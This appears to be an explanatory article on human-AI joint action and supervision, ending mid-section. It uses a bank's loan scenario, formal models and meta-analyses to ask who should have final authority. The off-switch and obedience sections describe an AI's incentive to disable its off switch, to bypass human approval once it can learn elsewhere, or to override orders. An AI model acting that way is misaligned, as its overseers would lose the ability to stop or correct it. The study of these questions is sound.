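# Human-AI joint action: how results depend on who supervises and on the biases of each side

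## What is human-AI joint action, and what does it mean to supervise it?

Human-AI joint action is the coordination of a person and an AI system to produce one shared result, such as a diagnosis, a flight path or a loan decision. Research on it draws on the psychology of how people act together and on engineering studies of automated machinery, which go back to at least the 1970s. Much of this research is about the quality of the shared result, which depends partly on the errors each side makes and partly on which side is the *supervisor* and which has *final authority*. The supervisor can check, change or stop what the other side does, and the side with final authority has the right to settle the decision when the two disagree.

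At a hypothetical bank, a loan officer works with a scoring model, a program that uses past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The bank refuses any loan when the risk is above 10%. An applicant asks for $20,000, and the model estimates her risk at 12%. The officer knows that her income fell last year only because she was on parental leave, and he would estimate it at 4%. Whether she gets the loan depends on which of five arrangements the bank has chosen.

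1. The AI advises and the human decides. The officer sets the 12% against what he knows and approves the loan.
2. The AI decides and the human may veto. The software drafts a refusal and sends it at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. If he has sixty other drafts to look through, it probably goes out.
3. The AI decides and passes hard cases to the human, which is *deferral*. The software settles everything below 5% and above 20% by itself and hands the rest to the officer. This applicant reaches him and gets her loan. Another applicant with the same parental leave and a score of 23% never does.
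4. The AI assigns work to the human. The software tells the officer to collect two more payslips, allows him fifteen minutes, recalculates and issues the decision. What he knows about the parental leave counts only if the form has a field for it.
5. Nobody checks. The score comes out at 12% and the refusal goes out.

*Delegation* means handing a case or a task to the other agent to decide or carry out. It can go in either direction: the bank delegates decisions to the software, and the software delegates a task to the officer when it requests payslips. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents and concluded that delegation combines execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. In their open-ended answers, participants often favoured an agent that did much of the work while a human stayed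 involved or made the final decision. Participants were rating written scenarios, so the findings are evidence about their preferences, not about how well such arrangements work.

### What carries over from joint action between people

Joint action is usually defined as any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change their environment (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006, *Joint action*). On their account, success depends on the participants' ability to share representations (roughly, to have the same objects and events in view), predict each other's actions, and integrate the predicted effects of their own and others' actions.

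Their review gives two experiments as examples. Clark and Krych had pairs build Lego models, with one person instructing and the other assembling. When the instructor could not see the builder's workspace, the pairs took longer and made more errors. Knoblich and Jordan had pairs keep a circle on top of a moving dot, where one person could only accelerate the circle and the other could only slow it down. The pairs learned to do this as well as individuals working alone, but only when a tone marked each button press, so that each person could hear when the other acted.

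Both studies had people on each side rather than a person and an AI, so they apply to the loan desk only by analogy. Still, an officer who sees a score of 12% but not the inputs behind it is in much the same position as the instructor who cannot see the bricks.

Shared intention is harder to apply to AI. The philosopher Michael Bratman contrasts two people walking together with two strangers who happen to walk side by side, and attributes the difference to an intention that the companions share. According to the website Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, the view that joint action involves shared intention is almost universal. Bratman's conditions, as *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets them out, are demanding: each party intends that they do the thing together, and do it because of both their intentions; each intention persists only while the other does; all of this is common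 knowledge; and each party responds to the other along the way. It would be odd to say that a scoring model meets any of these conditions.

Other machines may come closer, depending on whose theory one accepts. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, note that robotics researchers nearly always follow Bratman, because he defines shared intention by its content (goals, plans, knowledge of the other's plans), which a programmer can represent as information. Rival accounts rest on a special "we" mode of intending, on joint commitment, or on feeling for one another. Schmidt and Loidolt think that all of these require conscious experience, and that robotics has therefore adopted an impoverished version of joint action. Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration". They argue that a machine may have some independence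 in how it pursues its goals, but a human always chose those goals, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working beside the machine. At the bank, for example, management chose the goals, and the officer may not like them.

But coordination doesn't seem to need shared intention. Sebanz and colleagues point out that children start building castles together at around 12 to 18 months, when their understanding of other minds is far from complete. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reported on language-model agents that hadn't been told any other agent existed. Each had access to a store of notes described as being for its own convenience. Once a listing had shown an agent an entry written by another agent, the agent read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second implementation. The agents succeeded jointly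 only through that store, and the study doesn't claim that they intended to coordinate.

Dropping intention makes the definition very broad. Scharoun Benson and Bryden (2018), in *Response to Commentary*, mention the complaint that even the 2006 wording includes flocking birds. This breadth does little harm when judging results. Without intention, joint action is two or more agents coordinating what they do to produce one shared result, and an agent is anything that controls some part of the situation. By Schmidt and Loidolt's test, a hammer is not an agent, but the scoring model is, and an electric toy car programmed to steer barely qualifies.

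### Weight, veto and the choice of proposals

*Dominance* is how far one side determines the joint result. The simplest form is weight. Suppose the bank averages the two estimates and gives the officer's a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The joint estimate is then

*w* × 4% + (1 − *w*) × 12%

With equal weights this comes to 8%, and the applicant gets her loan. If the officer's weight is only one fifth, it comes to 10.4% and she doesn't get it. Whenever the officer's weight is below one quarter, the officer's opinion is included in the calculation but doesn't change the decision.

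A veto lets a supervisor block a decision but not make a different one. If a loan officer can veto refusals, he can stop a refusal letter, but the applicant still has no loan until someone proposes one. If he can veto only approvals, he can make the bank more cautious but not less.

One side can also dominate by choosing which options to propose. Suppose the software offers the officer three loans to pick from, of $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. He has final authority and nobody overrules him, but the $20,000 he would have lent is not on the screen. This form of dominance is easy to miss because every decision is recorded as his.

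*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes some of these distinctions precise using oracle machines from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is the human. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. "Trivial monitoring" has no real queries, and the human can only let the program run or stop it. "Endpoint action" has exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the output. "Involved interaction" has several, with no limit fixed in advance.

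Their example is a route planner, which may present one route to accept or reject, present several to choose from, or plan the whole trip with the driver, starting with where to go. The formal classes don't always match what a person can manage. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, but a person can't compare over a million routes.

Engineers had an older way of describing who does what, a scale of ten levels of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Their work was about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, but the scale spread far beyond that field. In its now standard wording, the human does everything at level 1. At the next levels, the computer offers a full set of options (2), a short list (3) or a single suggestion (4), carries out its suggestion if the human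 approves (5), or gives the human a limited time to veto it (6). At levels 7 to 9, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, either always (7), only on request (8) or only if its program requires it (9). At level 10, it acts without regard to the human.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by splitting a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The bank's software could be near the top of the scale for analysis and at level 4 for the decision. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Even so, software that assigns work to a person does not fit easily into the ten levels, which describe a computer taking over a person's task.

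Law and policy often use coarser terms. As Chiodo and colleagues define them, a human *in the loop* actively takes part in the system's operation, a human *on the loop* watches and intervenes when necessary, and a human *out of the loop* leaves the system to run without direct intervention. The officer who decides with the system's advice is in the loop, and the officer with a veto is on it. With deferral, the officer is in the loop for some applicants and out of it for the others. The officer who fetches payslips also counts as in the loop, so the term reveals little about who is in charge.

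### Authority on paper and in practice

Nominal authority is what the rules assign. Actual authority is the power to change the result, together with some use of that power. Suppose a bank's rules give every decision to an officer, who receives 80 files a day with an AI's recommendation already filled in. He can agree with one click, but to disagree he has to write a page of reasons to his manager. After a month he signs whatever the AI recommends. He still has nominal authority, and his name is on each refusal, but nobody checks the recommendations.

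Chiodo and colleagues warn that such a person can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame while the faulty system stays in use. The job dates back at least to 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of work in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do.

The officer may still have his authority even if he always agrees with the model, since a careful officer and a good model can reach the same decisions. We need to know whether the decision would have changed if he had judged differently, and whether he is forming a judgement at all. The notion of a real query covers the first question. The second requires evidence about the officer. For example, the bank could put deliberate mistakes in some files and see whether he catches them.

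A person's sense of being in control is weak evidence of whether they are. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review a flight-simulator study in which people felt less responsible for a manoeuvre the more of it the autopilot handled, as one would expect. But they also describe a game in which players moved a dot that responded with a delay. Players felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command.

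Officers can also have more authority than the rules give them, for example if the model nominally decides but they have learned that entering "teacher" instead of "supply teacher" takes three points off a score.

### Errors on each side

*Bias* is error that goes in one direction on average, as when the officer consistently rates self-employed applicants three points too risky. *Noise* is error that varies around the average in no consistent direction, as when he rates the same file at 6% on Monday and 11% on Thursday. *Short-sightedness*, or myopia, is giving too little weight to later consequences or too much to recent events. A model trained only on defaults in the first twelve months is short-sighted about a loan whose interest rate jumps in the second year. An officer is short-sighted if he turns down builders all week because one defaulted on Monday.

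The officer can also err in how he treats the model's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, he passes the 12% along although the payslip on his desk shows that the software took a monthly income for a yearly one. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. For example, after seeing the model miss one bad default, he ignores the model, though he misses more of them himself. Wheeler and colleagues cite some studies that found algorithm aversion and others in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's, so neither tendency can be assumed in advance.

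Some errors build up over time. In a *feedback loop*, a process's output becomes part of its later input. The bank retrains its model on repayment records, but applicants it refused have no such records, so a group that the model wrongly rates as risky stays out of the data that could correct the rating. *Drift* is a gradual, uncorrected move away from the intended state. A model meant to refuse 20% of applicants refuses 22% after one retraining, 25% after a second and 29% after a third, while no one monitors the rate.

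### Two yardsticks

Whether the officer and the model do well together depends on what they are compared with. *Augmentation* means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. *Complementarity* means that the human with AI does better than either one alone. Suppose the bank tests them on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The officer alone judges 72 correctly, the model alone 84, and the officer with the model's advice 79. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the officer with advice judges seven more loans correctly than the officer alone but five fewer than the model alone.

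The missing five come from the officer's overrides. Suppose he overrode the model on 15 of the 100 loans, correcting a wrong recommendation in 5 cases and rejecting a right one in the other 10. The total is then 84 + 5 − 10 = 79. When the model alone is more accurate than the officer alone and the decision is yes or no, complementarity requires him to correct more decisions than he makes wrong. A bank that compared 79 only with 72 would call the arrangement a success and miss that the model did better on these loans without him.

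## What do formal models say about which side should dominate?

A loan officer who worsens more of a model's decisions than he improves probably shouldn't have the final say. But if his errors differ from the model's, combining their judgments might produce better decisions than either would alone. We can use formal models to work out when this happens. In the formal models below, dominance means the weight given to each side's estimate, the power to refuse permission or override an order, or the advantage of working first. Their conclusions differ, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the human knows and what errors he makes.

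### Weighting two estimates

Before the bank lends against a house, it wants to know what the house would sell for. The officer and a program each give an estimate, and the bank averages them, with weight *w* on the officer's and 1 − *w* on the program's. From past sales the bank can work out each side's bias *b* and the standard deviation *s* of its noise, a measure of how widely it scatters. A common score for such estimates is the mean squared error: square each error, then take the average. For a single estimator this equals *b*² + *s*². For the mixture, if the two sides' noise is independent, it is

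(*w*·*b*H + (1 − *w*)·*b*A)² + *w*²·*s*H² + (1 − *w*)²·*s*A²

where H is the human and A the AI. The two biases share a bracket, so they can cancel. Noise can't cancel in this way, but averaging shrinks it, because a weight of one half leaves only a quarter of the squared noise.

Suppose the officer values houses $40,000 too high on average, with noise of $30,000, and the program values them $20,000 too low, with noise of $10,000. In units of $10,000, the officer alone scores 4² + 3² = 25 and the program alone scores 2² + 1² = 5. If the officer's estimate gets a weight of *w* = 0.3, the combined bias is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2, the noise terms add 0.81 and 0.49, and the pair scores about 1.3. The square roots of these scores give a typical error of about $12,000 for the pair, $22,000 for the program and $50,000 for the officer. The pair therefore shows complementarity, even though the officer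 alone is much less accurate than the program.

If the program values houses 2 units too high instead of too low, it still scores 5 on its own. But the pair at *w* = 0.3 scores about 8.1, and the best weight for the officer is zero. The pair does better than the officer alone, who scores 25, but worse than the program alone, so this is augmentation without complementarity.

A little calculus gives the general condition. Some positive weight on the officer helps the program if

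*b*H·*b*A < *b*A² + *s*A²

The right-hand side is the program's own mean squared error, which is 5 in both cases. The left-hand side is −8 when the biases are opposite and +8 when they agree. An officer whose bias has the same sign as the program's should get some weight only if his bias is below 2.5 units. His noise doesn't appear in the condition, so it affects how much weight he should get but not whether he should get any.

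If the bank knows both biases, it can do better by subtracting them from the estimates before averaging. That leaves only noise, so the officer's best weight falls to 0.1 and the pair scores 0.9. Most of his original weight therefore reflected how his bias offset the program's, rather than his skill at valuing houses. This makes the arrangement fragile. If an engineer removes the program's bias and nobody changes the weights, the program alone improves to a score of 1, but the pair's score worsens from 1.3 to 2.7 because nothing offsets the officer's bias any more.

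Correlated noise adds another term, 2*w*(1 − *w*)·ρ·*s*H·*s*A, where ρ is the correlation between the two sides' noise. At *w* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this raises the pair's score from 1.3 to about 2.0. With both biases removed, the officer should get a positive weight only if ρ is below *s*A/*s*H, which is one third here. A correlation that high is plausible. If the land registry has the wrong floor area for a house, the officer and the program will both misjudge that house. The officer's errors will also resemble the program's if he sees its figure before forming his own, and he may pick up its bias as well as its noise, so the bank would do better to collect his estimate first.

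The formula uses the same weight for every house. But the judgment of an officer who has seen that a house's roof has fallen in should get nearly all the weight for that house, and perhaps none for the next. Averaging makes poor use of knowledge that only one side has, and only in some cases. To use such knowledge, it may be better to let the AI propose and give the human a veto.

### Waiting for permission

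Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI system has a reason to let a human stop it. Their worry was that a system with a fixed objective can't achieve that objective once someone has switched it off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch. They modelled the problem as a game between a human and a robot, which can be any AI system. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

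- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot aims to maximise value for the human, so the two share a goal. If an action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, acting at once yields 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, only the good actions go ahead, which yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a rule requiring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the better of acting at once and switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good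 or bad.

Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off because the human's choice carries information about *U*. If something unrelated to *U*, such as lightning, operated the switch, waiting could never beat the better of those two options.

If the human makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 2.8(1 − *e*) − 1.8*e*, or 2.8 − 4.6*e*. This exceeds the 1.0 from always acting until *e* reaches about 0.39. At *e* = 0.35, the human is right less often than a robot that always acts (65% of the time against 70%), but is still worth asking. A bad action loses more than a good one gains, so blocking some bad actions makes up for a fair number of needless refusals.

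The value of supervision depends on which mistakes the human makes. If the human blocks a share *f* of the good actions and lets through a share *g* of the bad ones, waiting for approval yields 2.8(1 − *f*) − 1.8*g*. A cautious person who never lets a bad action through can block up to 64% of the good ones before the robot would do better alone. Someone who approves everything, like an officer who signs whatever the software recommends, yields exactly 1.0, the same as no supervisor.

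The robot's confidence matters too. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.7 to 0.95, acting at once yields 3.5 and waiting yields 3.8 − 4.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the human's error rate *e* is below about 7%. If the robot is certain of *U*, any chance of human error makes waiting the worse option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

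In their own treatment of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β = 0 is a perfect decision-maker and a very large β is close to a coin toss. With β = 4, the human in our example allows the +4 action 73% of the time and the −6 action 18% of the time, so waiting yields about 1.7. If the robot's probabilities for *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

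Δ = σ²·E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*, and C is the event that the human reverses what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the value gained because these reversals are informed rather than random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice follows the real value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the reversals were random.

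*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that neither the bell curve nor this pattern of human error is usually realistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. So the case for deference doesn't depend on the original paper's assumptions about those curves, although the pattern of error affects how much error is tolerable.

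An AI system that is extremely uncertain about what people want will always defer to them, but it can't pick out a good action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty and found that the human got the most value when that uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

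The game also omits factors that would weaken the result. It has a single round, and the human's decision is the robot's only further source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. The game also attaches no penalty to waiting. If each request used attention or caused delay worth 0.5, the tolerable error rate in our example would fall from 39% to 28%. A bank that sends its officer every file incurs this loss on every file, which is the reason for having rules about which cases to pass on.

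### Overriding an order

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop what the robot proposes. People also give orders, which sometimes don't match what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from past orders and acts on that estimate.

In their model, each action has measurable features, and the human's preferences are a set of weights on those features. At the bank, the features of a loan might be its monthly payment, its length and the risk of default. The human knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action, though serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as how much more value the robot achieves, on average, than it would have by following orders, so a robot that always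 obeys has an advantage of zero.

A robot that makes the best possible use of past orders provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided its model of the human is correct. The two behave identically only if the human never errs. This is because each order is a noisy sign of what the person wants, and the noise averages out over many orders. For example, after two hundred loans, lending software can infer how a loan officer trades monthly payments against default risk, and it can recognise a click that contradicts his other choices. Over time the robot follows an order only when it is the best one available. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the human makes more errors, but it takes longer to reach because each order contains less information.

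This is consistent with the off-switch game but limits what we can expect from it. The robot in that game defers because it is uncertain about the human's preferences. If it can learn those preferences by watching the human, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer.

The requirement that the software's model of the human be correct is a demanding one. Suppose the officer also considers whether an applicant has just come back from parental leave, but the software has no such feature. It will treat his decisions about these applicants as mistakes and override them. When Milli and colleagues left features out of the robot's model, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could perform worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did far less harm. The robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed,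 and it eventually reached the full advantage. They recommend erring on the side of too many features.

Misjudging how often the human errs can also change the robot's actions, depending on how it estimates the human's preferences. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the preferences that would make the observed orders most probable. A robot using this method chooses the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, because changing the rate scales all the estimated preference weights up or down together. The theoretically optimal robot, which starts from prior beliefs about the human, may choose different actions if it assumes the wrong rate.

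Maximum likelihood also makes it possible to test for missing features. A robot using it will follow the first order it receives unless no possible preferences could make that order the best choice. So Milli and colleagues had the robot obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, while it checked whether it would have refused each order if that order had been the first. If it would often have refused, its list of features was probably incomplete, and it kept obeying. Robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

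The test catches missing features, but I see no reason to expect it to catch a consistent human bias. If the officer always underrates self-employed applicants, his orders are consistent with one another, and the software will infer that he wants fewer loans to self-employed people. Milli and colleagues say that people are not really "noisily rational" and that researchers need to examine other models of human error.

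### Working first or second

Weights and vetoes don't cover the case in which one side finishes its part of a job and hands it over. In *Modeling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulated this case. Each agent's part is a chain of steps, and each step turns out adequate (1) or inadequate (0). An agent's payoff is its share of 1s, and the joint payoff is the average of the two. An agent with a memory takes a weighted average of its recent results, and its next step is a 1 if that average is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise.

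The simulation has three rules for using the past:

- *Recency-weighted adaptation* represents the human. The oldest result in memory gets weight 1, the next gets 2, and so on, so the latest counts most. This is a form of short-sightedness.
- *Uniform adaptation* represents the AI. Every result in memory counts equally.
- *Memoryless adaptation* ignores the past and tosses a coin at each step. It serves as an alternative rule for an AI that works second.

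Three parameters describe the task. *N* is the number of steps in an agent's part, and the AI's part is always longer than the human's. *K* is the number of past results an agent takes into account. *C* is the number of results the second agent takes over from the first as its starting history. When *C* is 0, the agents work separately, and each begins with *K* coin tosses.

Suppose *K* is 4 and the last four results, oldest first, are 1, 1, 0, 0. With recency weights, the average is (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3, so the next step fails. With equal weights, it is exactly 0.5, so the next step succeeds. From then on, the recency-weighted agent always fails and the uniform agent always succeeds. Neither rule can produce another success once an agent's memory holds only failures.

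This is why the order of work matters so much. In an example from Sen and Jakkaraju, a human's six results (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) pass to a uniform AI with a memory of four, which then takes eight steps and succeeds at seven. The table below adds a better and a worse human start under the same rules, and compares the uniform AI with one that tosses a coin for all eight steps.

| Human's six results | Human's payoff | Joint payoff, uniform AI second | Expected joint payoff, memoryless AI second |
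|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The uniform AI extends whatever start it gets, good or bad. The coin-tossing AI loses the benefit of a good start but recovers from a bad one. The full simulation, with 1,000 runs for each combination of parameters, shows the same pattern more weakly. Its payoffs cluster around 0.5, and Sen and Jakkaraju describe the benefit of random search after a poor start as modest but consistent.

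The highest joint payoffs in the simulation came from a uniform AI following a human who had done well. The average payoff for this arrangement was above the maximum for the reverse order. When the human came second, they discarded most of the AI's work because of recency weighting. In the range where this order worked best, the AI generated more than 3.5 times as many promising intermediate results as the human used. For someone working with a language model, the advice would be to write a precise specification and have the model develop it, rather than ask for a long list of ideas and pick one.

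One reason to be careful with this ranking is that the winning arrangement includes only humans whose own part went well, and their payoff makes up half of the joint score. A fairer comparison would be with cases in which the AI went first and also did well. The paper is also unclear about how much the AI should take over from a good human. Its main results favour a large *C*, but in its sensitivity analysis payoffs are highest and most stable when *C* is only 2 to 4.

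The model counts a tie, an average of exactly 0.5, as a success. Sen and Jakkaraju argue that this favours no agent because the rule is the same for all, but ties are more common for some agents than for others. With a memory of four, six of the 16 possible starting histories tie under equal weights and only two under recency weights. The uniform agent eventually settles into permanent success from 11 of the 16 histories, and the recency-weighted agent from 9. If ties counted as failures, the figures would be 5 and 7, and the human's recency-weighted rule would come out ahead. This small case shows that a minor coding choice can decide which agent looks better, though it doesn't overturn the results on order.

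Sen and Jakkaraju also tested the ranking on 33,860 company acquisitions. The task was to predict how far share prices would move around the announcement, beyond what one would normally expect. They fitted models to the deals from 2008 to 2013 and used them to predict those from 2014 to 2020, in three ways:

- For "expert first", they chose five deal characteristics from theory and built ten models, one for each possible set of three. A statistical method called LASSO, which drops terms that contribute little, then refined each model.
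- For "machine first", LASSO selected from all seven available variables and their 21 pairwise combinations. Here it stood in for a manager filtering the machine's output.
- For the "novice" version, nobody selected anything, and the model kept all 99 of its parameters.

Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted better than the machine-first model, and all ten beat the novice version. But none of the models beat a naive forecast that repeated the past average. The expert-first models were 0.17% worse than that forecast on average, the machine-first model 0.19% worse and the novice version 0.28% worse. Only three of the ten comparisons between expert-first and machine-first models were statistically significant, and the ten models overlap heavily because they draw on the same five characteristics. An algorithm also stood in for the human who came second, so no manager filtered anything.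 The test slightly supports the idea that choosing variables from theory helps a statistical model, but it gives very little support to any claim about people and AI taking turns.

Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge most of the model's limits. They say that the advantage of a uniform AI after a good start follows largely from the arithmetic of its rule, and that real people and AI systems don't update the way the model's agents do. The model has no penalty for searching, which favours long searches. The joint payoff is an average, so it can't exceed the better agent's payoff, and "complementarity" in the paper means only that a mixed pair beats two agents of the same kind. An early version called the memoryless rule "hallucinatory AI". The current version rejects that reading because a hallucinating system makes confident, systematic errors, which could keep a search stuck.

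### Where the assumptions differ

| | What dominance means | What the human contributes | How the human errs | What the AI pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimates | A larger weight | A second estimate | Fixed bias and noise | Not modelled |
| Off-switch game | Freedom to act without permission | Knowledge of the action's value | Wrong approvals and refusals | The human's interests |
| Obedience model | Power to override an order | Knowledge of their own preferences | Noise in the orders | The human's interests |
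| Order of work | Setting the starting point | Early results | Too much weight on recent results | A fixed updating rule |

The models' recommendations differ most for a human who makes many mistakes. In the weighted average, his judgment may deserve substantial weight if his bias runs against the AI's. In the off-switch game, he should have a veto as long as he stops enough bad actions. Milli and colleagues would have the AI learn from his orders and increasingly override them, and in Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation, an AI that comes after him should ignore his work. These recommendations can all be right because they concern different kinds of mistakes. A bank would have to find out which kind its officer makes before choosing among them.

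Both models that let the AI decide whether to defer also assume that it pursues its supervisor's interests, but the bank's software may not. If management has set it to maximise fees, the officer's refusals contain no information about how to earn more fees, so the software gains nothing by waiting for them. The result in the off-switch game then gives the bank no reason to expect the software to defer, and the officer's veto has to be enforced independently of the software's own calculation.

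All of the models also assume that the human's error rate does not depend on the arrangement. But an officer may well judge better when he checks ten drafts a day than when he checks sixty. Suppose he is wrong 10% of the time with ten drafts and 45% of the time with sixty. With the payoffs used above for the off-switch game, asking him yields 2.3 with ten drafts and 0.7 with sixty, while acting without him yields 1.0 in both cases. The software should therefore defer to him when he has ten drafts but not when he has sixty, unless the bank sends him fewer.

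## What happens when the human has the last word?

When researchers test people and AI together, they nearly always let the AI advise and the human decide. People usually do better with the AI's advice than alone. But when the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. Field records suggest this is because most managers and judges who overrule software do so in the wrong cases.

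### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included a paper only if it reported the performance of the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures of success, which gave 370 effect sizes.

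Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across these different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever side did better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). By the two measures from the bank's test of 100 loans, the combination therefore achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

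The gain over humans alone is probably somewhat overstated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for the loss, but it may be slightly overstated for another reason: picking the better of two measured averages tends to favour one raised by chance. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is much use for predicting results in a particular hospital or bank.

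The human-AI combination beat both sides when the humans were better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). It also did worse than the better side on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but that estimate is based on 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the idea. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no detectable difference.

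In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They point to experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, while people classifying bird photographs were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

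We can estimate how well these people chose between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that the two sides' errors are independent, and that the final answer is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. For the hotel reviews, exactly one side would then be right in about 48% of cases. Always siding with the AI would be correct in 69% of those cases, but people chose correctly in only about 60%. For the birds, exactly one side would be right in about 36% of cases. Always siding with themselves would be correct in 61% of those, but people chose correctly in about 86%. These figures are rough, because the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. But the gap between the two tasks is large, and it fits the suspicion that people who know birds can also tell when the software is wrong about one.

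### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used classifiers and similar tools, not systems that write text or produce images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover these newer systems with a meta-analysis that AI agents update on a schedule. The agents search for papers, screen and read them, and extract the numbers. By the release of 26 October 2026, they had gone through 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes.

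| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two collections hardly overlap, so the second is close to an independent replication. It doesn't show that the loss has grown, because the confidence intervals overlap and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the newer figure to −0.20. The comparison with whichever side does better alone also uses only 54 experiments, while the comparison with humans alone uses 451. Most researchers who test people with generative AI still don't report how the AI would have scored alone.

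Because an automated review can make mistakes, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand and had an AI model from a different developer check another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. They call their checks a sanity check rather than a formal test. The review accepts only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems in it will be older than those now in use.

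As in 2024, people gained most from AI that was better than they were. If models keep improving, there will be more tasks where the AI's advice makes the human more accurate, but giving the human the last word makes the result less accurate than the AI alone. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so it is still unclear whether explanations help. Dividing the work between the human and the AI was also associated with better results, as the next section discusses.

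### Managers who overrule a hiring test

To learn which decisions people make worse, we need records of the cases where they overruled the software and of what happened afterwards, because an average over experiments can't show this.

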